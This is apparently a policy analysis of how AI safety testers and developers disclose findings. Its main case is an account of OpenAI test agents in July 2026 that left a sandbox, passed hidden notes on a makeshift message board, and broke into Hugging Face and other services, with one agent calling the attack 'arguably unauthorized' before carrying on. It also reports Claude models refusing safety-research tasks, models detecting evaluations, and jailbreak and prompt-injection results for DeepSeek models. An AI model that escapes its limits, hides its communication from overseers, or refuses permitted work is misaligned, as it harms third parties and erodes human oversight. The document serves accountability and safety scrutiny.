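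Anthropic deserves credit for printing the criticism, but it also chose the date and could add its own explanation alongside. The public learned on the day the finished model went on sale that a tester had objected to an early version. Anthropic kept control of Apollo's findings for some time after that. Both METR and Apollo had concerns about the model, but when METR was reviewing the sabotage report that summer, it needed and received Anthropic's permission to talk with Apollo about what Apollo had seen in the early version.

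OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned release in October 2026, so the model never reached the stage at which a company publishes a system card. The news came out through the Wall Street Journal, as Reuters reported on 28 September. According to the Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said it had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

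The two cases show a gap in disclosure through system cards. If a model does badly in testing and is then repaired, the developer publishes a long document about it, but if it does too badly to release, the public may learn of it only from a newspaper. METR's freedom to publish whatever relies on public information would not help, because an unreleased model stays non-public. A shelved model poses less risk to customers, but its developer may already have used it internally, and other developers might want to know what went wrong. Regular reports on a whole company, like METR's in May, could cover such models.

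### Whether redaction leaves a tester independent

The argument for letting developers redact reports is that they can remove confidential facts while the tester still publishes its own conclusions. The objection is that a tester who wants access to the next model will soften its conclusions even if no one edits them.

Money is not the main problem in METR's case, since METR takes no payment from AI companies. It is funded mostly by donations, which it can't accept from employees of frontier AI companies. Its supporters include foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. METR's *Updates* page reports commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

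Access to unreleased models is harder to replace than funding, because donors can't buy it. In an older post about its role as an auditor, METR said the role depended partly on companies' willingness to work with it.

So far, though, METR has kept its access to Anthropic despite its criticism. It published its adverse review in May 2026, tested two new Claude models before their release in September, and received its widest access yet in October. This is decent evidence against the simple version of the objection, that a developer will punish a critic by shutting it out. It is weaker evidence about whether METR censors itself, because readers can't see what it decided not to write. Anthropic had also publicly committed to outside assessment, and dropping its best-known critic would have looked bad. A small, little-known firm does not have that protection.

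METR's own rules also limit what it discloses. METR (2026) tells its staff not to draw on non-public information when commenting on developers, and it restricts knowledge of an unreleased model to the researchers directly involved, who refer to it by a code name. Even confirming that METR does not have access to something counts as a slip, because it helps people work out what METR does have access to. These precautions are sensible for an organisation that holds other companies' secrets, but they mean that outsiders can conclude nothing from METR's silence about a model.

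A common standard could help weaker testers, who might cite it when a developer offers bad terms. The AI Evaluator Forum has produced one, AEF-1, which covers independence, access and publication. METR's *Careers* page lists it among the standards METR has contributed to.

Judging by METR's reports, a developer's right to redact can leave a tester's conclusions intact, especially if the tester may also say what the redactions affected. This arrangement is much less helpful to readers who want to check those conclusions. It also covers only reports, which take weeks to write, so it doesn't help anyone affected who needs an immediate warning. METR has since investigated incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic under separate terms.

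## The UK and US government testers: their agreements, access and publications

METR discloses roughly what terms it works under. The two main state testers, AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States, get similar access to unreleased models at public expense. Neither government appears to have published the detailed terms of a test. Britain has published general memoranda with developers, while the United States has issued only press releases about its agreements. The two testers differ even more in the findings they publish. AISI reports many of its findings on named models. CAISI published a few evaluations, mostly of Chinese models, and reportedly stopped publishing them in 2026.

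### The American agreements

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, housed in the national standards agency NIST and renamed CAISI the following year, signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST announced them in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each memorandum gives the institute access to the company's major new models before and after release. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding. NIST's announcement does not mention confidentiality or whether the public would learn what the tests found.

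In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier ones to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic "reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Neither version is public, so outsiders can't tell what the companies or the government gave up.

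The second announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, has more detail on how the testing works. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. The announcement doesn't cover publication, or who would warn an outsider if one of those models got out of a government test.

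### The British memoranda

The UK government signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025. Their full texts are on the government's website, as the technology minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The memoranda cover much more than safety, including the use of AI in public services. In its memorandum, Google DeepMind agrees to "enhanced technical information exchange" with AISI on what frontier models can do, signs that AI progress is accelerating, and new security risks.

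That is a promise to share information with AISI, and it does not itself give AISI the right to share that information with anyone else. The memoranda are statements of intent, and a tester would need a more detailed document to know how long a developer may spend reviewing a draft or what cuts it may request. UK AISI has also announced a separate research memorandum with Google DeepMind.

Freedom of information law has added little to the public record. UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reports that a consultancy filed a request about the OpenAI memorandum, and the technology department replied that it had "not undertaken any trials" under the agreement. The request was about government use of OpenAI's products, so the reply doesn't cover AISI's safety tests.

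| Agreement | What is public | Confidentiality and publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US with OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024 | Press release | Not mentioned |
| The same, as renegotiated by May 2026 | A sentence in a later press release and a spokesperson's remark | Not mentioned |
| US with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, 2026 | Press release | Classified testing allowed; publication not mentioned |
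| UK with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 2025 | Full texts | Google DeepMind's promises information exchange with AISI |
| White House review framework, July 2026 | Title, date and length | Text withheld |

### The framework that the White House withheld

The last agreement in the table might cover more of these questions than the others. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release if the developer volunteers, O'Brien reported for the Associated Press. Officials then wrote a framework for these reviews. It was supposed to set out requirements on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft. The final framework would not be public, Fortune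 (2026) reported, and smaller AI companies were unhappy about being left out.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (El-Mallawany, 2026) describes how four agencies handled the request. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days. The White House science office would not accept requests as attachments and asked for the request to be pasted into an email. The Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau had not acknowledged the request.

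The lawsuit sped up the process, and by mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026) qualified the headline of *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* with the words "very partly". The two sides then agreed on a narrower request, but the government refused that too on 30 October. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* presents the refusal as coming despite the September agreement.

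Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index that came with the government's refusal. The government withheld 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and said it could not separate out any part for release. One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Another 28 are mostly emails telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release. The government argued that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists.

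The government relied partly on the national security exemption, which protects properly classified material, to withhold the framework itself. But according to El-Mallawany, the White House had reportedly acknowledged in August that the framework was not classified. Officials may have classified it afterwards. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the exemptions apply.

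Protect Democracy's suit is about the White House framework and does not seek CAISI's agreements with developers, which nobody appears to have obtained through the Act. Commercial secrecy alone is unlikely to justify withholding those agreements in full. In a different lawsuit, The Intercept (2026) obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, on the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million.

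### The 2024 dispute over early access

The UK had problems early on with a promise about model access that had no public text. In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government early or priority access to their models for safety research. That November, at the summit he hosted at Bletchley Park, governments and leading AI companies backed government testing of models before release.

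In April 2024 Politico reported that most of this had not happened. OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without having given the institute early access, and Anthropic had released its latest models in March without a pre-release test by the institute. Only Google DeepMind had allowed something close to a pre-release test.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very difficult to implement, and that Anthropic was working with the institute on how to do it. Nick Clegg of Meta objected to companies having to jump through hoops in every jurisdiction, and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

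Sunak announced a commitment to early access, but the companies may have meant only a looser offer to cooperate. People who followed AI policy at the time believed that firm commitments existed. However, no published document specified which models the institute would get, or how long before release, so outsiders could not check whether the companies had broken a promise. A misunderstanding seems at least as likely as bad faith.

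Access improved quickly. Anthropic gave the UK institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024, and the UK and US institutes jointly tested an upgraded version that autumn.

### The 2025 complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

The next dispute was easier to judge because Google and other developers had by then signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised to be open about how they handled serious risks and to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders took part in assessing those risks.

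Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It told TechCrunch that it had not yet published a model card (a short version of a system card) because the release was experimental. Google published the card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and a fuller document on 28 April. It mentioned outside testers in the fuller document but did not name them.

In August, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its commitments. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter, and the former defence secretary Des Browne was among those who signed it. The signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety evaluations on a set timetable, and to name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, with dates.

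Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. It said its models go through rigorous checks "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception.

The public learned that a British state body had tested the model only when Google said so in a press statement, five months after the release. Google is right that the Seoul text sets no deadline and doesn't require a developer to name its testers. Its defence that the release was "experimental" is weaker, since anyone who used the model in March faced the same risks whatever Google called it. The parliamentarians complained only to Google, but AISI could also have disclosed the testing, unless its terms with Google, which are not public, prevented this.

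### How AISI publishes its findings

Under the policy it set out in February 2024, AISI would publish selected results, keep its methods confidential so that developers could not game the tests, and withhold proprietary or sensitive information. It has since published in several formats that differ in how much they reveal about a particular company.

AISI's first results, in May 2024, covered five models identified only by colours. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 pools results from more than 30 models. Formats like these can inform the public about the state of the technology without embarrassing anyone, but they don't help a customer decide whether to trust a particular product.

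Other findings appear in the developer's own documents. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a section on AISI's alignment tests of an early version. The same month, UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* introduced accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic had published of their work with state testers. According to CyberScoop, testers had found a way around Anthropic's safeguards that was so serious that the company rebuilt the safeguards' whole architecture instead of patching the flaw. Readers learned of this finding from Anthropic, after the repair. Waiting for the repair is sensible for security, but this sequence leaves the developer to describe the finding to the public.

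*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent report AISI has published in its own name. The researchers tested whether models working as research assistants inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5. A second model played the user and supplied the results of the tested model's actions. To make the setting realistic, the researchers inspected the requests sent by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and reconstructed how it works.

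They found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but human reviewers checked a sample and judged every case in it to be a false alarm. But Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, for example when the work would make a model less autonomous. Sonnet 4.5 also refused to help format some of the study's descriptions of test scenarios.

The study also shows that a developer's decisions about access can affect what a state tester can report. AISI could read the full written reasoning of the Anthropic models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. When the models reasoned before acting, the early Opus 4.5 raised the possibility in 17.1% of cases that it was being tested, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5 and zero for GPT-5. Souly and colleagues point out that GPT-5's zero is not comparable with the other figures because they could see much less of what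 the model was doing.

The researchers also acknowledge that they tested a limited set of scenarios and that a model might sabotage research only when confident that nobody would catch it. They don't say whether Anthropic or OpenAI reviewed the text. AISI could easily answer that in two sentences by following the example of METR's notes on independence.

AISI also summarised the work in a blog post, *Investigating models for misalignment*, which covers the three Anthropic models but not GPT-5, and describes the tests as part of an "ongoing collaboration with Anthropic". The post has no date, but in it AISI says that Petri, the testing tool it adapted, was released "earlier this year". Petri came out in October 2025, so AISI must have written the post before the end of that year, within about five weeks of Anthropic's release of Opus 4.5 on 24 November. The post already linked to a full case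 study, but the paper didn't go onto a preprint server until April 2026.

By late 2026 AISI was publishing results about named models soon after their release. Its 1 December post, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, reported that both OpenAI models had broken into AISI's most difficult simulated company network in every completed run. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but GPT-6 Astra had been out since at least September. In the same post, AISI disclosed that a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. The findings supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating of the models' cyber abilities, so publishing them caused no open conflict with the company.

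Another post that month, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic had released the model on 9 November. In these instances, AISI seems to have waited for the launch and then published within weeks. It is less clear what happens to its findings on a model that never launches.

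### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

The American institute also began by publishing on American models. It and AISI released joint technical reports on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, 28 days after the model's release, and on OpenAI's o1 that December, 13 days after its release. The institutes called their findings preliminary and warned readers not to treat them as a verdict on whether a model was safe to release.

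CAISI took a very different tone towards DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI needed no agreement with the company and did not have to let it review the findings. On 30 September 2025, about six weeks after the newest of the tested models came out, CAISI published an evaluation of three of them with a headline about their "shortcomings and risks". With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models in the comparison. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in material they encountered. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the evaluation's release to declare that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

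CAISI's security findings on DeepSeek's models are specific and useful to anyone considering installing them, but the political framing makes it harder to trust the choice of what to measure and what to put first. CAISI also assessed later Chinese models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and, according to Doolpa (2026), DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

CAISI's publications are therefore lopsided. It named Chinese models and gave percentages for their weaknesses, while the public heard about weaknesses in American models mostly from their developers. Much of this is probably because CAISI, like METR, depends on American companies for access to their unreleased models. CAISI's political superiors also had reason to publicise bad news about a foreign rival.

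In June 2026 the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials about the reported order and called for CAISI to resume publishing (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). It had not done so by November. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes a tiny division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If that arrangement lasts, the center's testers may no longer decide whether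 to publish their unwelcome findings.

### Should state testing be confidential?

The case for secrecy rests on security and candour. State testers handle models without safeguards and look for ways to misuse them, sometimes with classified knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks, so a detailed report could serve as a manual for misuse. Testing is also voluntary in both countries, and a developer will share more if it doesn't expect the details to become public. Anthropic said in a blog post, reported by CyberScoop, that deeper access could help government testers find more sophisticated vulnerabilities. The rebuilt safeguards are good evidence that private testing can make a product safer even if the public hears about it late.

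Critics of secrecy point to the government's current power over these models. El-Mallawany recounts that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend public access to its most advanced models worldwide within ninety minutes. The department then let undisclosed organisations use one of them, and it withdrew the controls on 30 June. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) raises the possibility that political donations could influence which companies get favourable treatment. It offers no evidence of this, but nobody can rule it out while the criteria and the list of participants are secret.

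Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework. They warned in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that a lack of accountability would probably cost the government public trust. Jake Taylor, whom El-Mallawany identifies as CAISI's founding director, has argued that trusted, independent testing standards matter more than any claimed risk of disclosure.

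Much of this disagreement goes away if each kind of information is considered separately. The arguments for secrecy are strong for attack techniques and unrepaired flaws, fairly strong for product details, at least until launch, and weak for the terms of an agreement. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a developer has, say, ten days to comment on a draft, and Britain has published its memoranda without evident harm. The names of tested models and the test dates are nearly as harmless once a model is public, and they were most of what the parliamentarians wanted from Google.

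The candour argument is harder to dismiss, because a company could stop volunteering. But AISI has published blunt findings about OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and still gets to test them, and METR kept its access to Anthropic after an adverse review. Developers also benefit from being able to say that a government has tested their product, as Google did when the parliamentarians complained. This gives both institutes more bargaining power over publication than CAISI's silence suggests.

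## OpenAI and Hugging Face: how the July 2026 attack became public

OpenAI was testing its own models in July 2026, so it did not need permission from an outside tester or another developer to disclose what went wrong. But it did not realise that the models had attacked Hugging Face until nine days after the attack began. By then Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack publicly, without knowing who was responsible.

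The test measured how well models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and meant to keep the models off the internet. Two of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, got online anyway and broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them pass. According to OpenAI's 26 August technical report, the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

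### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble well before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent (a copy of a model working through a task on its own) using an improvised message board where agents meant to work separately left each other notes. The team also saw agents accessing the internet without permission.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to the security test and found that the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice in its account of that day.

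Late on 4 July the agents' activity overloaded an internal service and took it down. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day and found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. It rebuilt the service, and on 6 July it told JFrog, the company that makes the software, about the flaw the agents had used. It restarted the security tests on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet.

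JFrog therefore heard from OpenAI within about a day. Security teams have a well-established routine for reporting a flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI seems to have had no routine that worked as well for reporting that agents had got out of a test environment, even to its own managers. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board. Both the team in May and the responders in June had seen it.

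OpenAI concedes in the technical report that, "with the benefit of hindsight", it could have responded sooner to some of these signs. The responders could not have known in June that Hugging Face would be attacked, but "hindsight" understates what they did know, since they identified the message board at the time and considered whether to stop the test. OpenAI also had legal reasons to choose its words carefully. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company that week and that other states had asked it to preserve documents.

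### Hugging Face's announcement

OpenAI dates the intrusion to Saturday 11 July through Monday 13 July. Hugging Face later traced the agents' actions back to 9 July, but it estimated that they had spent only about two and a half days inside its systems (quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*). The two accounts are therefore compatible.

Hugging Face first made the attack public on 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company said that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems, and that it did not know which model the agent ran on. It had informed law enforcement and was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' or partners' data. It promised to contact affected parties directly as required, and advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

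Hugging Face suggested that the attacker had either jailbroken a commercial model or used an unrestricted open-weight one. Both guesses were wrong, because the model's developer had reduced the safeguards for a test. The announcement was still useful, because users could protect their accounts without knowing who the attacker was.

On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI began shutting down the test but still saw no connection between the activity and the attack on Hugging Face.

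On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. In its own investigation, it had also found the same storage account and the address of an OpenAI server. The software developer Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this is how OpenAI learned that its models were responsible. OpenAI made this public on 21 July.

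### How long it took

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion five days after it began and probably within three days of detecting it. The length of OpenAI's delay depends heavily on which event it is measured from.

| Starting point | Days to notice, 20 July | Days to publication, 21 July | What the delay measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27 June: alert, and advice to let the test run | 23 | 24 | Time since responders had a reason to stop the test |
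| 5 July: OpenAI opens an internal incident | 15 | 16 | Time since OpenAI knew that agents had taken over a service |
| 11 July: intrusion begins | 9 | 10 | Time Hugging Face went without hearing from the source |
| 16 July: Hugging Face's announcement | 4 | 5 | Time OpenAI took to recognise a published attack as its own |
| 19 July: OpenAI's alert | 1 | 2 | Speed once OpenAI's monitoring had led to an investigation |

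Counting from 19 July favours OpenAI most, and it is a fair measure of how honestly the company behaved once it knew. Counting from 11 July is fairer to Hugging Face, which had to contain and investigate the attack without OpenAI's help. The delay from 27 June shows how much time OpenAI had to prevent the attack. It isn't really a disclosure lag, because the attack hadn't happened yet.

OpenAI's conduct in the four days after Hugging Face's announcement is harder to excuse. Hugging Face had written that the attacking agents appeared to run on software built for security research, and that they had spread through its systems over a weekend. OpenAI had been running agents on a security test that weekend, and knew that such agents had taken over one of its internal services a week earlier. Many other organisations run similar software, but the description still gave OpenAI good reason to check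 its own logs as well as ask about its data.

The blogger thezvi, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, gives OpenAI some credit for disclosing quickly once it knew, but notes that Hugging Face had already gone to the authorities. Hugging Face also had the address of an OpenAI server in its evidence, so it might well have identified OpenAI on its own. OpenAI's quick disclosure is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if a victim had noticed nothing.

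### OpenAI's first post and the demand for more

OpenAI titled its first account as a partnership between the two companies "to address security incident during model evaluation". OpenAI (2026) admitted that its models had carried out the attack, said it had reduced their safeguards for the test, and credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack. OpenAI published these facts, which were the most important ones, within a day of learning that it was responsible.

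OpenAI's post gave no dates for the attack, OpenAI's alert or its notice to Hugging Face. It did not mention the message board, the June alert or the July outage, and it called the test environment "highly isolated". OpenAI described the break-in at Hugging Face and, immediately afterwards, wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". Most readers would take this to mean that OpenAI had spotted the attack on Hugging Face. According to the August report, OpenAI's alert was about what agents were doing on its own systems six days after that attack had ended.

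Fortune reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) that by 24 July several prominent people in AI wanted more information from OpenAI. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research centre at Georgetown University, said the company should share "far more details" so that others could learn from the incident. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and now chief scientist at the startup Thinking Machines, wanted a detailed transcript. He asked how the agents had rationalised what they did, and whether the agent in charge had known about the hacking. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, posted a list of 13 points to explore, including whether the two models had colluded.

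OpenAI replied that it was conducting "a thorough review" with outside advisers and would publish a technical report afterwards, but gave no date. Its president, Greg Brockman, had told journalists the day before that the company was still trying to understand everything that had happened.

OpenAI had a good reason to wait before answering Schulman's questions, because a hasty explanation of the models' reasoning could easily have been wrong. By early August it had searched more than 7 billion logs, and *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) puts the computing cost at between $4 million and $15 million. But OpenAI didn't need to do the same work to establish that it had opened an incident on 5 July and received an alert on 19 July. It could have published both dates in its first post, marked as preliminary if necessary.

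### The other companies

On 28 July OpenAI added seven points to its post. In one of them, it disclosed that the models had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and into "a few accounts" during other tests. OpenAI did not name the services and said it would continue to notify their owners directly.

The same day, Modal, a cloud computing company, told Reuters that an OpenAI agent had accessed its systems (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). A day later, Hugging Face amended its account to make clear that the agent had got into an application run by one of Modal's customers, and that Modal's infrastructure was intact.

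The agents first ran code in that customer's application on 9 July, and the public heard about it 19 days later, compared with 10 days for OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face. OpenAI's August report names Modal but refers to another affected company only as "Organization 1". It says that the agents used an account there for storage and that there is no evidence of wider harm to the company. Its section on third parties does not date the notices, so outsiders can't work out how quickly OpenAI warned either company.

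Organization 1 may have asked OpenAI not to name it, and OpenAI would have had good reason to agree. But much less has been published about these smaller intrusions than about the one at Hugging Face, even though they are a better test of OpenAI's disclosure habits because Hugging Face had already made its own intrusion public. When reporters asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 July whether the agents might have hacked more systems, he said, "There could be, yeah."

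### Hugging Face's reconstruction and the Black Hat talk

Hugging Face published a long technical account on 27 or 28 July, a month before OpenAI's. It gave the exact dates of the attack for the first time and reconstructed about 17,600 agent actions, most of which had failed. It also named Anthropic's models as those that had refused much of the work when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with them. OpenAI contributed to the account, but Hugging Face could not explain how the agents had got out of OpenAI's test. On 28 July, Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, called the account extremely detailed and noted that people were still waiting for OpenAI's side.

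OpenAI gave much of its account on 5 August at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. Two of its staff, Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton, said the agents had been exchanging messages since May. They also said a similar incident had happened inside OpenAI days before the attack, a detail that SC Media (2026) reported as new. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem before it resumed work.

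Forlini (2026) observes in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* that companies usually give details like these in a written report. OpenAI gave them in a talk because the conference's organisers had invited it to speak. Many viewers praised its candour, and the speakers did volunteer facts that embarrassed the company. The talk made the details public three weeks earlier than OpenAI's report would have. But the video didn't appear until the day after the talk, and people who wanted a dated record had to assemble one from it, as Willison did. Neither his timeline nor the Axios story includes the June alert or the decision to let the test continue.

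### What came out in August, and what did not

OpenAI's technical report, published five weeks after the company's first post, added the June alert, the observation in late May, and a timeline of events to the minute. The table below shows how long OpenAI, or at least some of its staff, had known certain facts before the public did.

| Fact | Known inside OpenAI | Public | Days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
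| OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face | 20 July | 21 July | 1 |
| Agents had already taken over an internal service | 5 July | 5 August | 31 |
| Staff let the test run after an alert | 27 June | 26 August | 60 |
| A team had seen agents getting online | Late May | 26 August | About 90 |

The facts that reflected worst on OpenAI's decisions came out last. OpenAI may have published in that order to protect its image, but an honest investigation could have produced the same order, because a technical cause is usually easier to find than the reason a warning never reached the right manager. The people who wrote the July post also may not have known about the earlier signs.

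The report also discloses that on 26 May, more than six weeks before the July attack, OpenAI's agents used other people's Hugging Face credentials to create a repository on the site during unrelated research. OpenAI found no evidence that the two events were connected. The report's description of the May event doesn't mention when OpenAI noticed it or told Hugging Face.

Forlini (2026), in the Fortune article *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had not published the prompt it gave the agents and did not respond to a request for comment on this. She also found OpenAI's report less technical than Hugging Face's, with no code and none of the striking messages between agents that OpenAI had shown at Black Hat.

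The missing prompt is the most serious of these omissions. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI told the agents to stay within the test environment, or whether the prompt's wording encouraged them to try anything. The complaint about messages is weaker, because OpenAI quoted several of them in the summary it published the same day, along with excerpts from the agents' reasoning. In one excerpt, an agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" before carrying on. These excerpts partly answer Schulman's question about how the agents rationalised their behaviour, though OpenAI chose which ones to publish. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, had asked for the agents' records themselves, with sensitive details removed.

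Outside investigators received many of those records, but METR (2026) and Redwood Research mostly examined the period 7–13 July, and OpenAI's response was outside their scope. The public therefore relies largely on OpenAI and the press to learn what the company's staff knew in May and June.

On 29 September the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the employees, executives answered that testing had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time, and added no security measures. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the passage. In OpenAI's account, warning signs failed to reach the leaders who needed them. The two accounts could both be true, since the emails were about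 monitoring in general and not about the agents' message board.

### From a security problem to misalignment

OpenAI's description of the cause also changed. In July it called the attack a "security incident" and described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. In August it wrote that the models had taken actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and called the incident a "warning shot". In September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* said the company had first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue".

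The July wording was more incomplete than false, because the models did exploit security flaws. But treating the problem as one of security had practical consequences even before the attack. After the outage on 4 July, OpenAI repaired the flaw, told the software's maker and restarted the tests. Those steps would be sensible after an ordinary security breach, but they did nothing about the agents' tendency to look for a way out when they were stuck on a task. The agents found another way out within about a day.

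Under OpenAI's new incident plan, monitoring should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. A rule like this would probably have stopped the test on 27 June. The plan sets no deadline for telling outsiders, and on that subject it only requires OpenAI to clarify who decides on "coordinating affected-party notifications where appropriate".

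## The METR and Redwood investigation at OpenAI: terms and disputes

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, METR published a proposal for how outside researchers could investigate such incidents. The next day, METR and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI to investigate this one, and they started work that evening. They learned a good deal that OpenAI had not made public. But OpenAI limited the questions they could answer and could cut non-public information from their report, so critics disputed whether the investigation was independent.

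### What METR had proposed

METR wanted AI companies to systematically log cases in which agents act against people's intentions, and to investigate the worst ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Ideally, independent researchers would run those investigations, or at least review them closely.

The investigators would establish which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards, and how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident. They would ask whether the agents had deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in the models' training and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would address it.

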